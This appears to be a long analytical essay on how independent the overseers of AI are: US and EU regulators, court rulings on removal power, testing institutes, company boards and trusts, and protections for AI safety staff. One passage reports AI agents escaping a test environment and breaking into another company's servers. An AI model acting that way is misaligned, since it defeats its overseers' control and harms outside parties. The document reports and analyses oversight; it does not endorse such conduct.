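These figures are invented, but the same calculation works on real data that identify each judge. The result would still not show that the judges who stayed were afraid. The attorney general can issue rulings that bind immigration judges, so a judge may refuse more claims because the law has changed. The claims may also be weaker, or fewer applicants may have lawyers.

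The sentencing studies suggest a better test of whether fear of dismissal lowered immigration judges' grant rates. New judges are on probation for two years, during which the department can dismiss them more easily. If fear was responsible, their grant rates should have fallen further than those of longer-serving colleagues in the same building, who apply the same law to similar claims. Judges who had already decided to retire should have changed least, as the retiring judges in Washington State did.

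The distinction makes little difference to the asylum seeker, but it matters more to anyone designing an office. Tenure during good behaviour would have prevented both effects, by keeping the existing judges in place and making them less afraid. It would not have stopped the government from filling ordinary vacancies with people who grant 10% of claims.

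## Regulators and the governments that appoint them

Judges in the United States and the European Union are protected by a constitution or a treaty, while regulators are usually protected by an ordinary statute. A court may decide that the legislature had no power to grant that protection. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that Congress had no such power for most American regulators. European courts have upheld protection for some regulators, but it is unclear whether those rulings cover the ones who supervise AI.

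### Ninety years of protected commissioners

The American rule began with William Humphrey, a former Republican congressman who joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1925. He was a poor example of neutral expertise, since he had close connections with lumber companies that the commission had investigated. President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed him in 1933 because he wanted someone more sympathetic to his economic programme. He did not accuse Humphrey of anything the statute counted as cause. Humphrey died during the lawsuit over his dismissal, so his executor collected the back pay.

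The Supreme Court held in *Myers v. United States* (1926), a case about a postmaster, that presidents must be able to remove executive officers. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), it unanimously made an exception for the Federal Trade Commission, because the commission's work was partly like a legislature's and partly like a court's. The Court wrote that someone who holds office at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence" against the other's will. Hamilton had made the same argument for giving judges secure tenure. Congress later created dozens of commissions on the same pattern.

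The Court began to narrow the exception in 2010. In 2020 it struck down for-cause protection for the single director of a consumer finance agency, though its main opinion suggested that Congress could solve the problem by putting a commission in charge. That solution remained available only until 2026.

### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not claim to have cause. They were among dozens of protected officials he removed from such commissions, according to the Congressional Research Service. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court let the president keep her out of office during the case and then ruled against her.

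In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts concluded for the majority that the president must be able to dismiss the people who use executive power on his behalf. He reasoned that the Constitution grants "the executive Power" to one president, who needs other people to help carry out the laws and is responsible for what they do. He relied on a 1789 debate in the first Congress about setting up the executive departments, in which James Madison argued that removal was part of the executive power and that Congress had no right to reduce it.

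The FTC makes binding rules, investigates companies and decides cases against them in its own hearings, and sues in federal court. Roberts classed all three activities as executive. When an agency carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, he wrote, "it exercises executive power—no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". He was rejecting the terms used in *Humphrey's Executor*, which had called the FTC's functions "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". The majority overruled whatever remained of that decision.

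Slaughter argued that Congress had built much of the government relying on the old rule. Roberts answered that commissioners protected from the president are still subject to politics and often become more dependent on Congress. He argued that voters know whom to blame if the president controls the commissioners.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that the Constitution does not mention a power to dismiss officials. She read the 1789 debate as being about whether the president had such a power at all, not whether Congress could limit it. She also argued that a commission's other safeguards depend on secure tenure. A seven-year term gives little protection if the president can end it at any time, and a president can get around a rule that both parties must have seats by dismissing the other party's members. By the time of the ruling, only two of the FTC's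 five seats were filled, both by Republicans.

She also wrote that the Court had given the president a power "unknown even to the English Crown". This has some basis, though the Stuart kings' dismissals of judges make it sound exaggerated. The legal historian Jed Shugerman reports in The Regulatory Review's *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service?* that the Crown could not remove the holders of many high English offices. Shugerman is hardly neutral, since the dissent relied on his research, but the claim about court clerks that John Adams quoted also suggests that the Crown's removal power was limited.

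Roberts's argument about accountability resembles Brutus's, and it too has more force for officials who write rules than for those who decide cases. Voters can reasonably expect a say in how an AI rule balances safety against cost and speed, but a company's popularity with the president should not affect the decision about whether it broke the rule. The majority nevertheless treated both writing rules and deciding cases as executive work when the FTC does them. Roberts's argument is also weaker in a president's second term, when voters can no longer remove him.

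Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, saw a related danger. Congress gave the commissions wide powers to make rules and decide cases on the assumption that presidents would not control them. Presidents now control them, and Congress would probably need enough votes to override a veto to take the powers back. He wants the courts to return lawmaking to Congress and disputes to independent judges and juries.

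### What the Court left open

The majority did not define the limits of executive power. It suggested that a body with only "investigative and informative" functions might lack such power, because it could be seen as helping Congress to legislate. It declined to decide whether Congress may protect judges outside Article III, such as those of the Tax Court. It did not discuss inferior officers, who work under a more senior official. The Court had allowed Congress to protect some of them from dismissal in 1886 and 1988.

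None of these exceptions is secure. The dissenters listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, among the bodies now at risk. They also asked why the Tax Court should be different if deciding cases inside the executive branch is an executive act. The government's lawyer accepted that the logic of his argument also applied to inferior officers.

Shugerman is a little more hopeful. He thinks the majority has kept a protected category for people who decide cases, without using its old name. As possible support, he notes that a day later the Court let the head of the Copyright Office, Shira Perlmutter, stay in her post while she challenged her dismissal. This is weak evidence, because the Court said its order was not a ruling on the merits.

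### Why the Federal Reserve was different

On the same day, the Court protected Lisa Cook, a member of the Federal Reserve's board. In August 2025 the head of a federal housing agency had accused her of mortgage fraud. President Trump posted "Cook must resign, now!!!" and tried to dismiss her for cause, the first such attempt in the central bank's 111 years. Her 14-year term runs until 2038.

The government did not dispute that Congress could protect the board's members. It argued that the president alone decides what counts as cause. By five votes to four, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court disagreed and let her stay in office while the case continued. Roberts, who again wrote the opinion, set out four rules:

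- Courts can review whether the president really had cause.
- The threshold for cause is "substantial", and depends partly on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to the member's duties.
- The president must first explain the evidence and give the member a chance to reply, though this can be in writing.
- A court can keep the member in office during the lawsuit if the challenge is likely to succeed.

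Roberts wrote that without such limits, any alleged misstep could become a pretext for dismissal, and that members would know this when they voted. Thomas Denman had made much the same point in Barrington's defence. The Court did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong. The president may try again to remove Cook if he follows the proper procedure.

The harder question was why Congress could protect Cook but not Slaughter. Roberts answered by pointing to two early national banks. The first Congress created one in 1791, and its directors answered to private shareholders. The president could appoint and remove only five of the 25 directors of its successor, founded in 1816. Roberts took these banks as evidence that the founding generation wanted to keep monetary policy away from politicians, and he placed the Federal Reserve in the same tradition.

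The comparison can be criticised from both sides. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the early banks had no executive power, whereas the board is a federal regulator. Shugerman, who disagrees with Thomas about nearly everything else here, thinks he was right about that. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who was in the majority in both cases, said more openly that he did not want to risk destabilising the economy by leaving the board's status in doubt.

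An AI regulator could make a similar argument about consequences, since political control of safety decisions might also do great damage. The historical argument would be harder to make, because nobody regulated anything like AI in 1791. Congress probably could not avoid this problem by having the Federal Reserve regulate AI, because the majority declined, in a footnote, to suggest that Congress could add regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy.

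### An imagined AI commission

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States had no comprehensive federal AI statute as of August 2026. If Congress passed one and created an AI Commission modeled on the FTC, the commission would have five members with seven-year terms, no more than three of them from one party, and the president could remove them only for cause. It would write safety rules for developers and sue those who break them, and it could hear cases itself and impose fines.

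| Function | Probable status after *Slaughter* | Protection for the people who do it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing binding rules | Executive | None against dismissal at will |
| Suing developers | Executive | None against dismissal at will |
| Hearing cases and imposing fines inside the commission | Executive | None against dismissal at will |
| Hearing cases in a separate court outside Article III | Undecided | For-cause protection might survive |
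| Only investigating and reporting | Possibly not executive | For-cause protection might survive |
| Hearing cases in an Article III court | Judicial | Tenure during good behaviour and protected pay |

Any one of the first three functions would probably be enough to expose the commissioners to removal without cause. A court would then probably strike down the for-cause rule and leave the rest of the statute in force, as the Supreme Court has done before. The president would then control a powerful AI regulator that Congress had meant to be independent. Congress could try to prevent this by stating in the statute that the commission's powers lapse if its members lose their protection.

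Dismissal would also affect these commissioners differently from most judges. If a commissioner earns 200 a year and an AI company would pay 320, the yearly loss in the earlier calculation is 200 − 320 = −120, so a dismissed commissioner would gain 120 a year. Neither the fear of losing a salary nor a guarantee against pay cuts would sway such a person much. The president's main gain from dismissal would be the chance to appoint someone else, as with the immigration judges.

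#### Quorums and voting rules

The Congressional Research Service lists several ways Congress could still limit a president's influence. These include requiring a quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present before a commission can act, and requiring a supermajority, which is more than a bare majority of votes.

The wording of a supermajority rule matters a good deal. Suppose the president dismisses the two AI commissioners from the other party, leaving three of his own. If the statute requires the agreement of two-thirds of the *sitting* members, those three can act alone. If it requires four votes, they can't act until the Senate confirms a fourth member, who must come from outside the president's party. The president could look for a sympathetic outsider, but he would still need that person's vote.

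These rules can stop a president from using the commission against a company he dislikes, but they don't help if he wants the commission to do nothing. A president who thinks AI regulation is a nuisance could dismiss two members, nominate nobody and leave the commission unable to act.

Whether a president benefits from leaving the commission without a quorum depends on what developers may do in the meantime. If they may release any model until the commission objects, a paralysed commission cannot stop them. But if the law requires the commission's approval before a powerful model is released, developers have to wait, and the president has a reason to fill the seats. Requiring prior approval would therefore protect the commission better than a quorum alone. It would also delay safe models during every political dispute, and Congress might soon repeal it for that reason.

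#### Senate confirmation

The Senate can refuse to confirm a bad replacement, and a president who expects this may hesitate before creating a vacancy, but the Senate cannot keep a commissioner in office. Like removal on address, confirmation gives little protection when one party controls both the executive and the legislature.

#### A body that only investigates

Congress could instead create an office that tests AI systems, investigates accidents and publishes its findings, but cannot make rules or punish anyone. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", so such an office may have the best chance of keeping for-cause protection. But it would depend on Congress, which could pressure its investigators as colonial assemblies pressured judges.

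An investigator without power to punish can still be useful. A public report that a model helps people make weapons would be awkward for its developer and for a government that wanted to ignore the problem. But the investigator would need access to models before release. If a developer refused, someone would have to sue to get it, and the majority in *Slaughter* put the discretion to sue at the core of executive power.

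#### Article III courts

Under Gorsuch's approach, the commission would write rules and bring cases under the president's control, while federal judges with tenure and salary protection would decide whether a developer had broken the law and what it should pay. Congress could use the ordinary district courts or create a specialist Article III court, as it did with the short-lived Commerce Court.

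This would protect a developer well against a president who wanted to punish it, because the president could not dismiss the judge. It would protect the public much less against a president who wanted to favour a developer, because judges can't decide cases that nobody brings. Letting states or injured people sue would reduce this problem for harms that have already happened, but stopping a dangerous release usually requires someone to act earlier, with access to the developer's evidence.

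### The Hungarian data protection supervisor

European Union law takes almost the opposite position. A 1995 EU directive required the authorities that supervise the use of personal data to act "with complete independence". According to Peers (2014), the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Germany for making its data protection authorities too accountable to parliament, and against Austria because its authority was formally part of the civil service and might have appeared partial.

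András Jóri became Hungary's data protection supervisor in September 2008 for a six-year term. A new constitution replaced his office with a National Authority from 1 January 2012, and he had to leave nearly three years early. On the prime minister's proposal, the president appointed someone else to lead the Authority for nine years.

In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), before the Court of Justice of the European Union, Hungary argued that independence meant freedom from instructions while in office and gave nobody a right to remain there. It also argued that it had reorganised the institution, which any country was entitled to do, and that Jóri had not wanted to lead the new one.

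The court held that freedom from instructions was not enough. If a government could end a supervisor's term early whenever it liked, the constant threat of removal might lead to "prior compliance", in which the supervisor does what politicians want without being told. The court therefore required member states to let supervisors finish their terms unless existing legal grounds for removal applied. Hungary could reorganise the office, but the new body had essentially the same tasks, so Hungary should have arranged for Jóri to serve out his term.

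Under the Hungarian ruling, a government cannot remove a data protection supervisor by renaming the office and appointing someone else to do the same work. The ruling closes the gap that Congress used against the circuit judges in 1802.

The remedy was less impressive, since the court only declared that Hungary had broken the law and left the government to decide how to comply. It ruled on 8 April 2014, less than six months before Jóri's term would have ended anyway. Hungary had pointed out that reinstating him would mean dismissing his successor early, which would break the law again. Accepting that argument rewards a government for filling the post quickly, but the argument is hard to answer once years have passed. The Polish judges did better because the court issued a provisional order in their case.

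Hungary also made the good point that a supervisor who hopes for a second term, or for another public post, may also try to please politicians. Jóri's own post had been renewable once. The court did not really answer this point, since it only protected supervisors from losing their current term.

### Weaker rules for AI authorities

The General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the directive in 2018, turned much of this into detailed rules. Article 52 requires complete independence and forbids members of the authorities to seek or take instructions. It also requires each authority to have enough resources, choose its own staff and have a separate public budget. Article 53 allows dismissal of members only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. This is close to tenure during good behaviour for a fixed term, with incapacity as an added ground for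 removal. Neither article forbids pay cuts.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is vaguer. Article 70 requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias" and to have adequate money and staff, but it does not set a minimum term or list grounds for dismissal. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the changes entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments replaced only paragraph 8 of Article 70, on the advice that authorities may give to companies, so the requirement of independence is unchanged.

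| | Data protection authorities | National AI authorities | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence required | Complete independence | Independent, impartial and unbiased use of powers | No separate guarantee from the European Commission |
| Grounds for dismissal in EU law | Serious misconduct or no longer meeting the conditions of the job | None listed | Ordinary staff rules |
| Money | Adequate resources and a separate budget | Adequate resources | Adequate resources, subject to the normal budget process |

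The Hungarian ruling may be of limited help to a dismissed AI regulator. Its reasoning about prior compliance applies equally to AI, but the court was interpreting the words "complete independence". It also relied on the EU's treaties and Charter of Fundamental Rights, which specifically require independent supervision of personal data but have no such rule for AI. The court also protected Jóri's term under existing national law. If a country gives the head of its AI authority no fixed term, the government may be able to dismiss that person without breaking any promise.

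Some AI regulators have better protection. For high-risk AI in policing, border control and the courts, Article 74 requires countries to use their data protection authorities, or other bodies set up under equivalent conditions, as regulators. The government itself often uses the AI systems in these areas, so it makes sense for the stronger rule to apply there.

The 2026 amendments also moved some important work from national authorities to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Office now has sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, probably including the chatbots that large AI companies run on their own models. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, question staff and order companies to give it access to their systems.

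A large developer can't pressure the AI Office by threatening to leave one small country, and no single national government can dismiss its staff. But the Office is part of the Commission, which also proposes legislation, negotiates trade agreements and promotes European industry, so its superiors may have reasons to go easy on a company. Austria lost its case partly because its data protection authority belonged to the civil service it was supposed to supervise. The AI Office would probably fail the same strict test, although EU law does not apply it to the Office.

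The amendments provide for the Office to have adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so those who set the EU budget still decide how much it gets. Companies can challenge the Office's decisions in the Court of Justice, which helps a company the Office has treated too harshly but does little for the public if the Office never opens an investigation. A national authority that suspects a violation can ask the Office to look into it, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why.

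### Government testing institutes

Some governments also employ people who test advanced AI models but have no power to regulate them. The main American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the country's science and technology ministry. Staff at both bodies do not have a judge's tenure or protected pay, and depend for job protection mainly on the rules that cover other government employees.

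In the United States, an agency can normally dismiss a civil servant who has completed probation only over conduct or performance. The employee can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but the president can now dismiss the board's members. Shugerman reports that the board stopped calling itself independent after an appeals court ruled against its members' protection from dismissal and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. A 2026 rule also put "tens of thousands" more federal jobs into an exception to civil-service protection, as Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter*. The exception is meant for jobs that influence policy, which might include that of a tester who advises on whether a model is dangerous.

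New staff are easier to remove than established staff. In early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed probationary employees across the government, including some at NIST. The AI institute there was about a year old, so its staff were probably more exposed to dismissal than those of an older agency. The White House's 2026 budget request also proposed cutting NIST's funding by about $325 million, although Congress decides how much the agency gets.

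British civil servants traditionally serve at the Crown's pleasure, as judges did under James II. Statutes now let them claim unfair dismissal, but tribunals usually award compensation rather than reinstatement. That may deter a minister from dismissing a tester out of irritation, but not a government that thinks an unwelcome test result would harm it far more than paying the compensation.

The British and American governments did not need to dismiss anyone to change what their AI institutes worked on. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June, the US Commerce Department dropped "safety" from its institute's name and gave it more work on foreign AI systems. Security is a sensible priority and there are good reasons to test foreign models, but finding faults in a leading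 American model is more likely to upset people in Washington than finding them in a Chinese one. If the government can choose which models the institute tests, giving the testers secure jobs will not ensure that they examine the ones that matter most.

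## Overseers and the AI companies they oversee

Most people who examine advanced AI models work for the company that built the model or need its permission to do so. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) suggest testing an overseer's independence by asking who can remove the overseer and who pays them. Judicial tenure and salary protection address these two concerns. Most overseers of AI companies can be removed by the company, are paid by it, or both.

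Employees are the clearest case. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, an employer can normally dismiss a private-sector employee at any time without giving a reason, unless the law forbids the real reason. A safety researcher there in effect has tenure at pleasure, but could probably find another good job fairly easily if dismissed.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

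In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published its report in late August. About a month later OpenAI dismissed both men, along with Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team.

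OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose what each of them had done (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

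Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. They denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and denied leaking a story about one of OpenAI's models to the press.

Korbak said OpenAI had told him in a meeting, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable so people can monitor it. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

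Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT staff to remove it, but they had not. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

These accounts do not settle who was right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping secrets, and it may have had evidence it could not publish without revealing more secrets. But the procedure looks poor on either account. The three had heard rumours about a memo to the board, but they wrote that it "was never raised with us", so they had no chance to answer it. *Trump v. Cook* requires the president to give a Federal Reserve governor that chance. A similar rule would still have let OpenAI dismiss someone for a proven breach of confidentiality.

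The letter's main concern was the effect on colleagues. The three argued that if conduct that had been normal in September could get someone fired in October, everyone at OpenAI would have to guess what was allowed. Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives later asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). In an opinion article, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argued that the dismissals exposed the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he is not a neutral observer. But the risk he describes does not depend on OpenAI having acted in bad faith, because other employees could not see the evidence either way.

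OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He had written a memo about protecting the company's models from foreign spies and shared it with the board. According to the blog post *OpenAI #8*, he said the company gave him an official warning for doing so. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal, and the reason it gave him concerned a document he had shared with outside researchers. People who work on AI safety often need to talk to outsiders, and it is not always clear which details they may share. A breach of confidentiality can therefore be a real offence, a pretext or some of both.

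### Shares as a form of pay

AI companies pay their researchers partly in shares, so a researcher who gives an unwelcome opinion could lose shares as well as salary. Suppose a safety researcher earns $1 million a year and could earn the same at a rival company. Dismissal would not reduce the researcher's yearly pay. But if the company could also cancel $3 million of shares that the researcher had already earned, a 10% chance of losing them would have an expected cost of $300,000.

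Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign even though his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After protests, OpenAI said it would release former employees from the agreements, according to *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, credited the company for this but said people might still fear "being fired and sued for damages".

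A rule barring companies from ever taking back shares that employees have earned would be fairly similar to the Compensation Clause, and it would burden an honest company very little. It would not cover shares promised but not yet earned. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *United States v. Will*, holding that judges' raises became protected only once they took effect.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

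In 2023 OpenAI's overseer was a nonprofit board that controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive. The board's independent directors owned no shares in the company. On 17 November four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the public no details.

Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to resign, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, three of the four directors who had voted against him, left the board. Fortune (2024) describes them as the board members focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Kokotajlo told the magazine that his worries about the company's culture had begun before these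 events.

Nobody outside the board could dismiss these directors, and they had no financial stake in keeping Altman happy. They still lost, because their decision worked only if the staff stayed. The employees had money at stake, since they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. They may also have suspected that the board was behaving recklessly, which was reasonable when it would not explain its decision. A law firm later reviewed the affair and concluded that the board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

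Secure tenure would not have saved the three directors. Like Peter Oliver, the Massachusetts chief justice whose jurors refused to serve, they needed other people's cooperation. If the board had published its reasons, it might have kept the support of more of the staff. Judges give reasons for their rulings partly because they too need other people to carry out their decisions.

### Trusts, committees and boards

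Three large AI developers have since set up, or already had, bodies that are meant to be independent of their managers.

| | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main power | Choosing directors | Delaying the release of a model | Overruling Meta on individual posts |
| Length of service | One-year terms | As long as the foundation's board keeps the member on the committee | Three-year terms, three at most |
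| Who can end it | Fellow trustees, who elect the next trustees | The foundation's board | Trustees, but not because of a decision about content |
| Money | Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic | The foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI | A trust that Meta funds |

Under the trust Anthropic described in 2023, the trustees choose a share of the company's directors that grows over time to a majority, and they can remove the directors they have chosen. A trustee who defied the company's managers would need only the other trustees' approval to serve another term. But the one-year terms are very short, and large enough majorities of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, much as a legislature can abolish a court. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Anthropic is preparing to list its shares publicly. New shareholders may be less attached to the trust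 than the present ones.

OpenAI's committee has become more independent since it was formed. When the company set it up in May 2024, Altman was a member and it could only make recommendations to the full board, according to Fortune (2024). He left that September, and OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, but its members still depend on the rest of that board for their places on the committee. The foundation received about 26% of the company in a 2025 reorganisation, so a decision that lowers OpenAI's value also makes the foundation poorer.

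Meta's Oversight Board has the protections that most resemble a judge's. Under its charter, the trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content, and nobody may withhold a member's pay because of how the board decided. Meta gave the trust that funds the board $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022, so Meta could not cut off the money after a single unwelcome ruling. But Meta chose the trustees, the members' terms are renewable, and the trust will eventually need more money from Meta.

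The board also decides much less than the other two bodies. Meta must follow its rulings on particular posts but only has to consider its wider recommendations, and the board has no say over whether Meta may train or release an AI model. There seems to be a trade-off between protection and power, since the best-protected overseers in the three bodies have the least power over AI. A company may find it easier to promise not to punish people whose decisions cannot harm it much.

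### The legal protection of data protection officers

All the protections in the table come from the companies themselves, but European law requires employers to protect certain employees. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on personal data and checks that they obey the law. Under Article 38(3), the organisation may not tell the officer how to carry out these tasks, and may not dismiss or penalise the officer "for performing his tasks". The officer must report directly to top management.

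The ban on penalties is broader than a judge's salary guarantee. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, penalties include delaying a promotion or denying benefits that other employees receive, and even threatening a penalty can count as one.

The weakness of Article 38(3) is that it only forbids dismissing an officer "for performing his tasks", so an employer can dismiss one for some other reason, or claim to. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on such a case in June 2022, in *Leistritz* (C-534/20). The German company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer in July 2018, less than six months after the appointment, because it was reorganising and wanted an outside firm to do the work. German law allowed the dismissal of such an officer only for just cause, meaning a reason serious enough to end the employment without notice, and a reorganisation did not qualify. Leistritz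 argued that Germany could not protect officers more strongly than the GDPR did.

The court disagreed. It read Article 38(3) as banning only dismissals connected with the officer's tasks, so the regulation alone would not have stopped a genuine reorganisation. But a country may add a just-cause rule, as long as an employer can still remove an officer who lacks the necessary skills or fails to do the job. The German courts then held the dismissal invalid.

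In the second case, an employee of the chipmaker X-FAB Dresden was both its data protection officer and chair of its works council, the elected body that represents staff. The company removed the employee from the data protection post in December 2017 at the request of Thuringia's data protection authority. In *X-FAB Dresden* (C-453/21), decided in February 2023, the Court of Justice held that a data protection officer has a conflict of interest if their other job involves deciding why and how the organisation uses personal data. It left the German courts to apply this test to the facts, and in June 2023 they ruled that a works council chair normally can't also be the data protection officer.

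### What a similar rule for AI safety officers would cover

A law could require each large AI developer to appoint a safety officer, and could protect that officer with a copy of Article 38(3). The company then could not dismiss the officer, withhold a raise or move the officer to dull work for reporting that a model was dangerous.

If Korbak had held such a post, a court might have had to decide whether his conversations with METR were part of his tasks. OpenAI would have had to show that it dismissed him for something else, such as passing on information METR did not need. It might have won, but it would have had to present evidence to someone outside the company.

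Without a just-cause provision like Germany's, the rule would let a company eliminate the officer's job by reorganising. Even with one, the company could cut the officer's staff or computing budget, although Article 38(2) requires an employer to provide the resources that a data protection officer needs. The company could also ignore the officer's advice, because a data protection officer has no power to stop anything.

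Applying the reasoning in *X-FAB Dresden* to safety officers would bar them from helping to decide how the company builds its models, so many of the best-qualified people would have to give up part of their work. Korbak, for example, helped write OpenAI's safety strategy and also dealt with its outside investigators. Separating these roles would make the officer more independent but probably less well informed. That might be worthwhile for one or two senior posts, but it makes little sense for a whole research team, whose members often improve a safety method by testing it themselves. The company could therefore still dismiss most of them at will.

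### Whistleblower protection in California

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, covers more employees but in fewer situations. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report this to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

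Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the law requires the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This makes it easier for the employee to win in court and helps with the problem of hidden motives that Breyer raised in *Hatter*.

But SB 53 protects employees only once they have made a qualifying report to a recipient on its list. METR is not on the list, so a conversation with METR would probably not be protected, however important it was. An employee who tells a manager that a test was badly designed, or that the team needs another month, may not be describing a specific and substantial danger, though much of a safety researcher's useful work consists of small objections like these.

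Secure tenure protects a judge's dull decisions as well as the brave ones, so a judge can keep the job without having to prove that a ruling exposed a catastrophe or why it angered the government. Under SB 53, a dismissed employee may have to spend years in court, and by then the company will have released the model. The law's advantage is that a company can still remove poor researchers easily, which would be much harder if every researcher had a judge's tenure.

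### Evaluators who need the company's permission

A developer cannot dismiss outside evaluators, because they do not work for it, but it can refuse them access, end it early or decline to renew an agreement. These measures have much the same effect as a dismissal, and no employment law applies to them.

Some evaluators have tried to avoid financial dependence on AI companies by refusing payment from them. METR is funded mainly by donations and does not charge AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and free computing. But an evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still lose donations if the developer cuts off its access. Suppose half of a nonprofit's yearly budget of 6,000 comes from donors who want it to work inside AI companies and would stop giving if it lost access. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing access from 20% to 50%,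 it reduces the nonprofit's expected donations by 0.30 × 3,000 = 900 a year.

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with about the same access as employees. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR such access in October. OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

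The choice of METR is evidence against one of the dismissed researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR. But the programme's terms were narrower than Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody had forced OpenAI to create it, but concludes that it does not meet that promise. Other safety researchers told NPR much the same (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

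In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. They are not taking payment, though OpenAI covers the computing and provides equipment. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

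Transluce did obtain some protection. It controls the rest of what it writes, can disclose what access OpenAI refused, and will give the complete version to the Safety and Security Committee. It can also take disputes with OpenAI over access or redactions to that committee. This is better than appealing to the manager whose work is under review, but the committee is still part of the organisation that controls OpenAI.

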